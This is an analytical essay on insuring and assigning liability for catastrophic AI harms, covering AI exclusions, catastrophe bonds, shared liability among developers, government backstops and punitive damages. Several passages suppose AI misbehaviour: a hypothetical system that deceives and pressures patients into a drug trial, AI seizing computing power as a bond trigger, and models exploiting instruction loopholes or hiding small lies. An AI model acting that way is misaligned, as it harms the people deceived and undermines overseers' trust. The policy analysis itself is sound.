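After setting a price, an insurer must still decide how much cover to sell. Its main worry with AI is accumulation, where one event leads to claims on many policies at once. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at a single company. He thinks they could not absorb a thousand simultaneous losses caused by a fault in a widely used model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*.

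### How one fault becomes thousands of claims

An insurer may set a sensible limit for each kind of policy it sells without noticing that one AI fault could use up all of them. Suppose thousands of companies use the same model to write software, and an update makes it leave a security hole in some of their programs, which criminals find. A retailer claims on its cyber policy for stolen customer records, and a software firm claims on its professional liability policy because its clients are suing it. A factory claims on its property policy after intruders make a machine overheat. Shareholders sue the directors of all three companies, who claim on their own policies.

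Insurers usually count on their other lines of business having an ordinary year when one has a bad year. Shared models and suppliers undermine that assumption, which makes them the hardest AI risk to insure, according to an industry report described in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*. The incidents and lawsuits that RAND examined are little help in estimating the size of such losses, because the incidents mainly involved misinformation and the lawsuits intellectual property.

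An insurer can reduce its exposure to hurricanes by selling fewer policies on one stretch of coast, but AI failures are not confined to a region. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that they could spread quickly across industries and countries (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). To limit its exposure to one model, an insurer would need to know which customers use it, including those that use it unknowingly through a supplier's software. CSIS considers the lack of this information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI.

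Reinsurance can concentrate the losses again. Suppose a reinsurer has agreed to pay 20% of the losses of ten insurers, and a faulty model costs each insurer $500m. The reinsurer owes $1bn, even if it has never dealt with a company that used the model. Insurers normally use reinsurance to spread losses too large for one insurer, but this works less well when they all claim at the same time.

### The new exclusions

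Insurers already carry much of this risk without having chosen to. Many ordinary business policies neither explicitly include nor exclude losses caused by AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and it accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk they cover, according to an Aon estimate in Hindustan Times. If a popular model failed badly, most of the insurance money would probably come from policies priced without considering AI.

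Cyberattacks once posed the same problem. Insurers first covered them under policies that didn't mention them, then excluded them, and eventually built a separate market for cyber insurance. According to National Law Review, AI insurance is following the same path. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, so cover against AI may also be slow to develop.

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from Verisk, a company that supplies data and forms to the industry. In January 2026 Verisk introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies, which businesses buy in case they injure someone, damage property or harm a reputation. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury and advertising injury (harms such as defamation and copyright infringement in advertising) involving generative AI. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover for advertising injury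 but leaves bodily injury covered, so a company could still claim if a customer was hurt following its chatbot's instructions.

Some insurers want broader exclusions. WR Berkley proposed to bar claims linked to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI was only a small part of a product.

The wording of an AI exclusion can matter as much as its subject. Suppose a shopper slips on a wet floor in a shop that uses AI to schedule its cleaners. The shop's insurance would probably still cover the claim if the policy excluded claims "for" AI-generated output, but might not if it excluded claims "arising out of" that output.

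By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. If insurers file separately in each state, that total could come from only about 48 insurers, each filing one exclusion in all 49 states. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

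Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but does not require it to, and few seem to have done so. AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusions, and it says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to buy from insurers that did not exclude it. CSIS fears that companies may give up AI if they cannot insure it. That has not happened, but it could happen quickly, because an insurer can add an exclusion whenever a policy comes up for renewal.

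### Cover for companies that use AI

Specialist insurers have begun to sell policies that cover AI explicitly. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched one for small businesses in March 2026. It would pay, for example, if a chatbot's faulty instructions for installing an appliance caused a customer's house to flood. CFC, another specialist, added AI cover to seven of its products in June.

Munich Re also covers errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50m. It insures the performance of one mortgage-screening tool, which it evaluated itself. CSIS finds that specialist policies generally cover at most $25m to $50m per customer. A $50m policy that included deepfake fraud would cover the £20m that the engineering firm Arup lost when fraudsters impersonated its staff in a video call.

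These policies can have large gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, so a customer that switches to a newer model may lose its cover unless it tells the insurer. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. A strict reading of that exclusion could rule out most of today's language models, because even their developers cannot fully explain them.

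Contracts with developers often leave business customers with much of the risk. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for an AI system under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If an error by the system costs the hospital $5m and the hospital's insurer excludes AI, the hospital bears $4.8m of the loss, even though it had little influence over how the developer built or tested the model. The liability limit also gives the developer less reason to prevent such errors, though it may still lose customers because of them.

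### Cover for the developers

A contract with the hospital doesn't bind people outside it, so anyone else injured in a catastrophe could sue the developer free of any limit the contract sets. Insurers could sue too, because an insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. Thousands of small claims against ordinary policies could therefore add up to one enormous claim against the developer, except where contracts prevented it.

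Even a claim over a false statement can exceed the specialist limits. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110m from Google, more than twice Munich Re's $50m limit. The company says an AI-written search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it.

The largest developers can buy more insurance than a typical customer, but far too little to cover a catastrophe. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* repeats a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300m of cover for new AI risks. OpenAI was also considering insuring itself with investors' money. This would help it manage lawsuits, but it would give victims extra protection only if OpenAI put the money beyond the reach of its managers and other creditors.

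George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but cannot find it. His company profits from demand for AI insurance, so he has some reason to emphasise the shortage, but OpenAI's reported limit is consistent with his claim.

Small policies can still help developers by showing regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the company and accepted some of its risk. But they are only weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because an insurer whose payout is capped at $50m has little reason to investigate what might cause a $100bn loss.

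Directors' insurance might put more pressure on the people who run these companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover executives if staff had reported a safety problem internally. Executives whose own money was at stake would have a good reason to fix the problem, but they could also become reluctant to let staff put concerns in writing.

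### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned in its autumn 2026 registration statement, published before its planned sale of shares to the public, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms "or at all", which could leave it with large uninsured losses. It also said in its summary of the risks, quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, that its contracts might not protect it sufficiently.

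Companies selling shares have good reason to disclose every risk they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out. Anthropic's list fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning therefore does not prove that insurers have refused a particular request, but it makes it hard for Anthropic to argue later that ordinary insurance would cover a catastrophe.

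Anthropic had $112.4bn in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3bn in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to its filing as quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from the newsletter thezvi. The total, $131.7bn, is about 88 times the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement, and more than the cost of the $100bn accident in the earlier examples.

But much of that money is already earmarked. Anthropic has agreed to spend around $450bn on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. Suppose a $100bn accident destroyed its business, and victims and cloud providers had claims of equal priority on its $131.7bn. Claims would total $550bn, so each creditor would receive about 24 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get about $24bn.

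This example is deliberately harsh. The cloud providers could reduce their claims by renting some of the capacity to other customers, and Anthropic could try to raise more money. Press reports suggested that the company might be worth $1.5tn to $2tn when it sold its shares, but investors would probably pay far less for new shares after a catastrophe. Coal mine regulators learned that a company's healthy finances can deteriorate before it has to keep its promise, and an AI accident could ruin a company's finances on the same day it creates the debt.

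### Where the supply of insurance may stop

Trout estimates that insurance for a novel AI catastrophe may be unavailable beyond about $500m. He puts the largest commercial insurance programmes of any kind at less than about $20bn. These programmes combine policies from many insurers. One might pay the first $100m of a loss, another the next $100m, and so on.

| Cover | Limit | Share of a $100bn accident |
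|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's cover for AI errors | Up to $50m | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 | About $300m | 0.3% |
| Novel AI catastrophe cover, on Trout's estimate | About $500m | 0.5% |
| The largest commercial insurance programmes | Under about $20bn | Less than 20% |

Trout's $500m estimate is plausible. It is close to the loss that Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb at one company, although Trout was estimating how much cover they would sell. It also equals the limit that the American nuclear insurers offer for each site, after almost 70 years in the business.

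Insurers and their partners can assemble nearly $20bn of cover for some customers, so a shortage of money cannot fully explain why they might stop at $500m for AI. They are also not confident that they understand the danger and how far it could spread. Better tests and incident records might increase the supply of cover considerably, but even a fortyfold increase would leave at least four-fifths of a $100bn accident uninsured.

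### Selling the risk to investors

Pension funds, hedge funds and other investors have far more money than insurers, and some already take on disaster risk by buying catastrophe bonds. Most of these bonds cover natural disasters, but some cover cyberattacks. No AI developer appears to have issued one for an AI catastrophe.

Such a bond might raise $400m and work as follows:

1. The developer sets up a special-purpose company to issue the bond. This keeps the money separate, so the developer's other creditors should not be able to take it if the developer goes bankrupt.
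2. Investors pay the special-purpose company $400m. The company holds the money as collateral in safe assets, such as short-term government debt.
3. The developer pays investors a yearly coupon, which serves the same purpose as an insurance premium. At 12%, this is $48m a year. Investors usually also receive the interest that the collateral earns.
4. The contract defines a trigger, the event that makes investors lose money.
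5. If that event happens, the company releases some or all of the $400m to pay for the harm. Otherwise investors get their money back when the bond ends, typically after three to five years.

The main advantage over insurance is that the special-purpose company holds enough money from the beginning to pay everything it has promised. An insurer that has underestimated how many customers could claim at once may go bankrupt when a thousand do.

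In January 2026 Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil set out a detailed version in AI Frontiers. They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. Because the danger is new and hard to estimate, they add another four to six times the expected loss:

*yearly coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%*.

Reti and Weil suppose that five large developers would each pay about $10m a year. At those rates, their $50m would support roughly $350m to $500m of collateral. They think the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years if regulators required cover or investors gained confidence. At that size, if the rates stayed the same and five companies still shared the cost, each would pay between $60m and $140m a year.

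The initial sum would roughly double what Trout thinks insurers would provide for one novel AI catastrophe. But five developers would share it, so if one used up the collateral, the other four would have no cover until they could sell another bond, which would be difficult so soon after a disaster.

A fully collateralized $2bn bond would also be expensive. It would cost $200m to $280m a year, about as much as the earlier $2bn policy from an insurer that could not use its capital for anything else. Investors might accept lower payments if AI risk were a small part of a portfolio that also included earthquake and storm risk, because one disaster would then cost them little.

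### Making safer developers pay less

Reti and Weil want the coupon to depend on how safe each developer is. An independent body would use audits and tests to score developers on a Catastrophic Risk Index, similar to a credit rating, and those with worse scores would pay a surcharge. The index could draw on the work of organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which already test models for dangerous abilities.

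The reward would be small at first. If each developer had $100m of cover, and the best paid 10% of that in annual premiums while the worst paid 14%, the difference would be $4m a year. That might pay for a few engineers, but not for the $300m precaution in the earlier example. With $1bn of cover each, the difference would be $40m. A developer might care more about the publicity, since a poor score could worry customers and regulators.

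The score would be only as good as the tests behind it. Unlike an insurer, thousands of investors trading a bond cannot inspect a developer or demand precautions, so they would depend on the organisation that produces the index. If a developer learned to score well without becoming safer, the coupon would still fall.

The bond's price might still provide useful information. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, it would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. That is possible, but investors might also stay away because the contract was unfamiliar or the bond was too hard to resell. The coupon, like an insurance premium, would not reveal the probability of a disaster.

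### When the trigger misses the harm

Investors and victims both need to know exactly when the bond pays. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages against the developer | The payment follows proven harm | Victims may wait years |
| Someone measures a defined event, such as an AI taking control of more than a set amount of computing power | Payment can be quick | The event may not match the harm |
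| AI-related losses across the industry exceed a set total | Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible | A careless developer shares the consequences with careful ones |

A measurable trigger can be a poor match for the harm done. If the trigger depended on how much computing power an AI had seized, the bond would pay nothing when a terrorist used an obedient model to design a pathogen. It might pay in full when an AI seized a large computing cluster for an hour and did no damage. Adding triggers would cover more disasters, but investors would charge more because they could lose money in more ways.

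Court decisions are more accurate but much slower. Lawsuits over Three Mile Island continued for 24 years, and an AI developer would have many chances to argue that another company's model, or a criminal's changes to its own, caused the harm. Suppose a $400m bond was due to end a year after an accident, but the courts took eight years to decide who was responsible. The special-purpose company would have to keep the collateral for seven extra years. If investors still required 10% a year, the delay would cost $280m, equal to 70% of the amount available to victims. Investors might accept a lower rate, but they would still want compensation for the wait.

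Reti and Weil suggest combining the two methods. A measurable event would lock the money in escrow, and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would secure the money but not pay victims any faster. It might be better to release part of the money immediately for medical care and emergency housing, as the nuclear insurers did for evacuated families, and hold the rest until the court decided. Investors would then have to accept that they might lose the early payments even if the court cleared the developer.

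The contract would also have to specify who received the money. If it went to a bankrupt developer, victims might have to compete for it with cloud providers and lenders. A trustee who paid victims directly would avoid this.

### When the developer writes the trigger

A separate proposal for "AI risk bonds" would let each developer define the harmful event that its bond covered. Its supporters argue that a fixed legal definition would soon be out of date, because nobody can list every way an AI system might go wrong. The proposal deals more with misbehaviour by present AI systems than with extreme catastrophes. Examples include exploiting loopholes in instructions and repeatedly giving false answers where accuracy matters. Independent auditors would rate the developer's safety practices and its choice of event, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

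The basic calculation is simple. If *q* is the yearly chance that investors lose everything, *s* is the return on a safe investment and *R* is the return on the bond when nothing goes wrong, investors who care only about averages need

*(1 − q)(1 + R) = 1 + s*.

To match a safe return of 4%, a bond with a 2% chance of loss must pay about 6.1%. Cautious investors would demand more, especially if they were very unsure how the system would behave. On this reasoning, a developer could reduce its costs by making its system safer, or just by disclosing enough about it to reduce investors' uncertainty.

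The supporters also expect investors to punish a developer that writes a weak trigger. This is reasonable if the trigger is vague, because investors cannot tell what they might lose, but doubtful if it is narrow. For example, if a system has a 2% yearly chance of causing serious harm, but the developer writes the trigger so that only one such event in 20 counts, the investors' chance of loss falls to 0.1% and the return they need falls from 6.1% to about 4.1%. The developer then pays less, and victims receive nothing in 95% of cases.

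Auditors could object to the trigger, but investors would have no financial reason to support them. If legislators wanted such bonds to compensate victims, they would need to set a minimum definition of the harm themselves, though they could let developers add other events.

Developers also know more than investors about their own systems. If a bond paid the same coupon regardless of private test results, a developer that had just seen an alarming result would be especially keen to sell one. Investors who suspected this would demand a higher coupon from every developer, and the safest developers might decide cover was no longer worth buying. Compulsory cover would keep the safer developers in the market, and disclosure rules would help investors tell which developers are safer. But some test results could be too dangerous to publish because they might show criminals how to misuse the model.

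### When every market falls together

Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because an earthquake in Japan, for example, has little effect on the rest of their savings. But an AI disaster would probably cause a sharp fall in the shares of AI companies, which many investors own directly or through pension funds. They would want a higher coupon for the risk of losing money on the bond and their shares at the same time.

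Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. For example, an investor might hold $10m of the bonds, with a 12% coupon, and expect AI shares to fall by 40% after a disaster. Betting against $25m of those shares would then earn $10m, offsetting the loss on the bonds. But if there was no disaster and the shares rose by 20%, the investor would lose $5m on the bet, more than four years of coupons. Options that pay only after a large fall would limit this loss, but the investor would have to buy them, and their price would probably rise with fear of an AI disaster.

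Insurers have a similar problem. They are competing to insure AI data centres, which Aon calls the industry's "biggest ever opportunity". If an AI catastrophe led companies to stop building data centres, insurers would lose some of that income while paying claims. They might also lose money on the shares they own.

A market crash should hurt the collateral less than the investors, since short-term government debt usually holds its value when shares fall. A bond that had already raised its money could therefore still pay victims during a crash. Replacing the bond afterwards would be harder, and surviving developers might find neither insurance nor investors.

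The amount of collateral also limits how much investors care about the worst outcomes. They lose the same $400m whether the damage is $1bn or $1tn, so the coupon gives a developer no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Reti and Weil believe the safety standards behind the bonds would also reduce extreme risks, which is likely only if the same precautions work against both smaller and extreme accidents. Even if the bonds reached $5bn and insurers added $500m, $94.5bn of the damage from a $100bn accident would remain uncovered.

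## Losses larger than any developer or insurer can pay

If a developer worth $10bn causes a $100bn accident and hands over everything it owns, the victims are still $90bn short. A legislature could make the developer's rivals pay the rest or promise taxpayers' money. Neither would help after a disaster that left no working courts or no survivors, so for such disasters the law would have to charge the developer beforehand.

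### Making rivals pay

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes collecting the missing $90bn from the other frontier developers, an arrangement he calls shared residual liability. He takes the idea from American states' guaranty associations, under which the other insurers in a state pay the claims of a bankrupt insurer's customers.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating this with a formula based on computing power, the size of a company's models and its revenue from AI. Suppose four other developers have to cover the $90bn:

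| Developer | Share of the industry's risk | What it would owe | Yearly saving if the careless firm halves its 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $36bn | $180m |
| B | 30% | $27bn | $135m |
| C | 20% | $18bn | $90m |
| D | 10% | $9bn | $45m |

The $300m precaution would save the careless developer only $50m a year, so the developer won't buy it. But its four rivals would save $450m between them, so they could pay the whole cost and still be $150m better off.

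None of the four would pay the $300m alone, so they would have to cooperate. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for detecting and preventing dangerous AI behaviour. They might also form a mutual insurer that offered more cover to members with better precautions. Many of the largest American law firms insure themselves this way, although they compete for the same clients.

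The four would still need some power over the fifth. Nuclear operators had such power over each other because a company that left their institute risked losing the insurance that the regulator required. Friedman leaves developers free to choose their own methods, but a legislature could give them similar power over each other by requiring every developer to belong to the mutual.

### Careful firms, careless firms and cartels

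Under this rule, careful companies pay for careless ones. Friedman proposes charging safer companies less, but his formula mostly measures size. Even if A took every known precaution, it would owe as much as a reckless company with the same computing power, models and revenue. Charges based on independent safety scores would be fairer if someone could produce reliable scores.

Sharing the cost might also make developers more careless. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. The $10bn developer would then have as much to lose as it does now, so its own incentive to be careful would not change, and any improvement would have to come from its rivals' pressure. Friedman argues that greater recklessness would make rivals watch each other more closely, but AI developers keep many secrets, which limits what their rivals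 can see and act on.

Friedman would consider exceptions for a developer that was close to an important safety breakthrough, or whose staff and technology might otherwise go to a less scrupulous company. In those cases, its rivals could pay before it went bankrupt, as a loan. This has some appeal in an emergency, but a developer that expected such help would again be counting on a rescue.

The payments could also bankrupt other companies. If D had only $4bn, the other three would have to pay another $5bn, probably while their own customers and investors were leaving. A yearly limit on payments, like the one for nuclear operators, would reduce this danger but make victims wait longer for compensation.

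Competition law is another obstacle. If rival companies agree to delay a new product, customers may suffer even if the companies say the delay is for safety. American courts judge many such agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass this test, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation are lawful.

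Shared test results and accident reports should be fairly easy to exempt from antitrust law. Agreements about release dates are harder to exempt, because delaying a dangerous model may be the most useful precaution, but a cartel would also want to delay releases. A regulator could approve each delay separately.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill spreads liability less widely. It would hold developers jointly liable when they belong to the same chain of development, such as a company that trained a model and another that modified it. A victim could collect the full damages from either one. This is easier to justify because both helped create the system, but it brings in no money from unrelated developers.

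Shared liability might cover a $100bn accident, but the developers could not raise anywhere near the $16tn that Friedman cites for Covid-19.

### A government backstop

A government can borrow and tax on a much larger scale. CSIS, a Washington research institute, recommends preparing a federal backstop for AI losses, to sit above two layers of private money. It takes its illustrative figures from a July 2026 industry report:

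1. Private cover would pay roughly the first $500m.
2. A pool funded by the industry would pay the next part, up to a total in the low tens of billions of dollars.
3. The federal government would pay above that.

CSIS models this on the nuclear scheme, but a firm federal promise would go further than current nuclear law. Under that law, if an accident at a large reactor causes losses greater than the industry's funds can cover, Congress considers the excess afterward.

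CSIS wants the government to build the backstop in stages. A national database of AI incidents would come first, and state insurance regulators would map which losses companies could no longer insure. Congress could then decide whether a backstop was needed and, if so, how large it should be. Some experts doubt that one is needed. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because a specialist insurance market would grow, as one did for cyberattacks.

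CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. The government would indeed pay no cash, but a free guarantee is a subsidy even in years without an accident, as with the nuclear liability cap. It can also change how developers behave before any accident happens.

### How the terrorism programme divides a loss

The United States already has a government backstop for terrorism insurance. Insurers and reinsurers withdrew from that market after the attacks of September 2001, and property lenders worried about buildings without cover. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which insurers must offer terrorism cover to business customers and the government pays part of the largest losses.

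Under current law, the programme pays only if an attack costs insurers more than $200m in total. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, until the total reaches $100bn in a year.

Suppose an insurer collected $1bn in relevant premiums and has $2bn in claims from an attack. It pays the first $200m and a fifth of the remaining $1.8bn, or $560m in all, and the government pays the other $1.44bn. Insurers pay nothing for this in advance, but the Treasury can recover some or all of its share later through a surcharge on business insurance.

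Nobody knows how well the programme would work after a large attack. Mike Flood, who sponsored the latest bill to renew it, said it had never had a claim (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). It may still have been useful, because it lets building owners buy cover that their lenders want. Banks argue for keeping it on these grounds (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026).

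Congress created the federal terrorism insurance programme for three years and has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373–15 to extend it by another seven years. The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills still differ on important thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). A temporary AI backstop might last just as long, even if private insurers became able to replace it.

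The terrorism programme would not pay for most AI catastrophes. The Treasury secretary must certify an event as an act of terrorism before it pays, which rules out accidents. FDD (2026), a national security research institute, similarly expects terrorism to cause only a fraction of the cyberattack losses that companies want to insure, and asks for a separate federal programme.

CSIS wants an AI law to state in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who decides. A dispute over wording can delay payment for years. Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war barred Merck's claim for the 2017 NotPetya attack, and did not settle until January 2024. The House's terrorism bill would require the secretary to announce within 30 days that a certification review has begun, so victims would at least know that a decision was pending.

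### Why a cheap promise subsidises risk

Suppose private insurance and the industry pool cover the first $20bn of the $100bn accident and the government promises to pay the other $80bn. With a 1% yearly chance of an accident, this promise costs taxpayers an average of $800m a year. The $300m precaution would cut that average to $400m.

| How the government charges | Fee without the precaution | Fee with it | Does the developer take the precaution? |
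|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| The same fee for everyone | $800m | $800m | No |
| A fee that follows the risk | $800m | $400m | Yes |

The precaution also reduces expected losses in the private layers by $100m a year, which is too little to justify its cost even if insurers passed on the whole saving.

A flat fee is still better than none. Like a crude insurance premium, it would lead the owner to shut down the system that earns only $400m a year. With no fee, the owner would pay at most $200m a year for the private layers and keep running it.

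Free cover probably does less harm in terrorism insurance than it would in AI. A shop owner can do little to prevent a terrorist attack, whereas an AI developer chooses how to train, test and guard its models. Even so, the industry report that CSIS cites calls the terrorism programme a subsidy in practice and points to evidence of moral hazard.

Even without a formal backstop, developers may expect the government to rescue them, which may weaken their incentive to limit risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that a formal programme could reduce this moral hazard, but that it would need risk-based fees to do so well.

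### Paying for a catastrophe that has not happened

No backstop can pay for human extinction, and a smaller disaster could still destroy the courts and banks that victims would need. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, who also helped design the AI catastrophe bonds, proposes charging developers for these dangers through lawsuits over smaller accidents. Courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's actual losses.

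Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures patients into taking part, and some of them become ill. Those patients can sue over their illnesses. But the accident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and its next deception might have been far more harmful.

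Suppose the system had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10tn disaster when the developer released it. The expected loss was $100m. Suppose also that there was a 1% chance of a smaller accident that would reveal the same danger. If that accident happens, the court adds

*$100m ÷ 0.01 = $10bn*

to the ordinary damages. Before release, the developer faces a 1% chance of paying this $10bn, so it expects to pay $100m on average. That equals the expected harm from the disaster, and the developer has a reason to prevent it even though nobody could sue afterwards.

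Weil gives the full formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*.

*S* is the punitive damages for one victim, and *N* is the expected harm that no court could compensate. *CP* is that victim's actual loss, and *CT* is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. If the smaller accident did $50m of harm and had a 1% chance of happening, *CT* is $500,000. Counting the patients as one victim makes *CP* $50m, so *CP ÷ CT* is 100, and multiplying the $100m by 100 gives $10bn.

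The last two terms measure how much precautions against an accident also reduce the risk of catastrophe. *EP* is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only a tenth. *EA* is the average of this value across all accidents that a court could compensate. A victim of deception would usually receive more than a customer who lost the same amount through a billing error, because precautions against deception usually do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

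Weil defines *CT* as expected harm, but also suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm a system has actually done. In this example the actual harm is $50m, so *CP ÷ CT* would fall to 1 and the punitive damages to $100m. Before any accident, the developer would then expect to pay only $1m, a hundredth of the right amount. To correct this, courts would have to include in their estimate the chance that no warning accident would happen.

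Weil's rule can also run into the judgment-proof problem it is meant to solve. The $10bn award already equals everything our developer owns. If the warning accident had only a 0.1% chance of happening, the award would be $100bn. Insurance could help, but Weil says in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that, as he understands it, policies stop at around $10bn. Some states, including California, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so a legislature would have to change that rule too.

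### Could courts do the calculation?

Trout has four objections to Weil's plan. Weil had answered most of them a few months earlier in the AXRP interview.

This would require a large change in the law. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards far above the victim's own losses may violate the constitutional right to due process. The $10bn award is 200 times the $50m loss. Weil agrees that judges are unlikely to make this change. A state legislature could remove the malice requirement, and he thinks a statute that warned developers in advance might satisfy the Supreme Court.

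Trout also doubts that lawyers could find enough smaller accidents linked to the catastrophic risk. Weil replies that developers only need to expect such accidents to be likely. In principle, the threat of damages could work so well that no court ever had to award them. But he concedes that some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first, and that preventing those would require other policies.

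Developers might also remove the warning signs without removing the danger. For example, they could train a system to stop telling small lies that patients notice but leave it willing to tell a much larger one. Weil acknowledges this risk in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and says it is why courts should give so much weight to how closely the accident and the catastrophe are related.

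Trout's third objection is that juries would estimate the danger erratically. Weil thinks errors matter little as long as juries are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. His argument is less convincing when a developer cannot pay the largest awards. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $2bn or $18bn when the right figure is $10bn. The average award is correct, but a developer with only $10bn would pay either $2bn or $10bn, an average of $6bn.

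Finally, Trout thinks companies would learn little from such awards about what to fix, and might spend their money on lawyers instead of safety. Weil argues that regulation demands even more knowledge, because officials would have to know which precautions worked, while a jury would only have to judge how dangerous the system was. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) rejects reliance on lawsuits altogether, calling them "actively perverse" in some respects for frontier AI. He wants officials or independent experts to investigate and reduce the risks before harm occurs.

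### A public fee for each training run

Trout instead proposes charging developers for the risk before training. Every developer above a threshold of computing power would have to join a public indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would promise to pay for the disasters the programme covered.

The basic calculation is

*fee = probability of disaster × cost of disaster*,

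added up over different kinds of disaster. With a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10tn loss, the fee is $100m. Weil's rule makes the developer expect to pay the same amount, but the public fee doesn't depend on a smaller accident happening first. A developer also cannot escape it by going bankrupt after the catastrophe.

The fee is therefore a tax on risk. If the fee is $100m, a $20m precaution that halves the risk saves the developer $50m and is worth buying. A training run that would earn only $60m in profit before the fee is not worth doing. The fee discourages developers from taking risks even when the possible outcome is extinction, although in that case the government's promise to compensate victims would be worthless.

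Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by an estimate of how efficiently the developer uses them. A developer that halved its calculations by finding a method twice as efficient would pay the same fee. This would close one loophole in ordinary computing thresholds, if officials could keep up with new methods.

But a fee based only on effective compute would be the same for careful and reckless developers with the same compute. It would resemble the old nuclear indemnity fee, which Trout himself criticises for giving operators almost no reason to take more care. Research that reduced the danger for everyone could lower the fee in later years, but to reward one developer's precautions, the government would have to estimate that developer's risk separately.

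Weil raised this problem in the interview when he compared lawsuits with a tax. A carbon tax is fairly easy to set because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, but two AI systems of equal size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Weil doubts that anyone can measure the difference before release and thinks an accident would give courts better evidence.

### Asking experts without letting them lie

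A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and a regular survey would supply the probabilities. The respondents would include independent experts, insurers and the developers themselves, who may know things about their systems that others don't. To encourage honest answers, Trout proposes paying respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

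Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A simplified version of the score is

*score = log (actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)*.

Suppose survey respondents must say whether a training run has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. On average, they predict that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. Everyone who said yes therefore scores log₂(30/15) = 1. The share saying no is 70% instead of the predicted 85%, so those respondents score log₂(70/85), or about −0.28.

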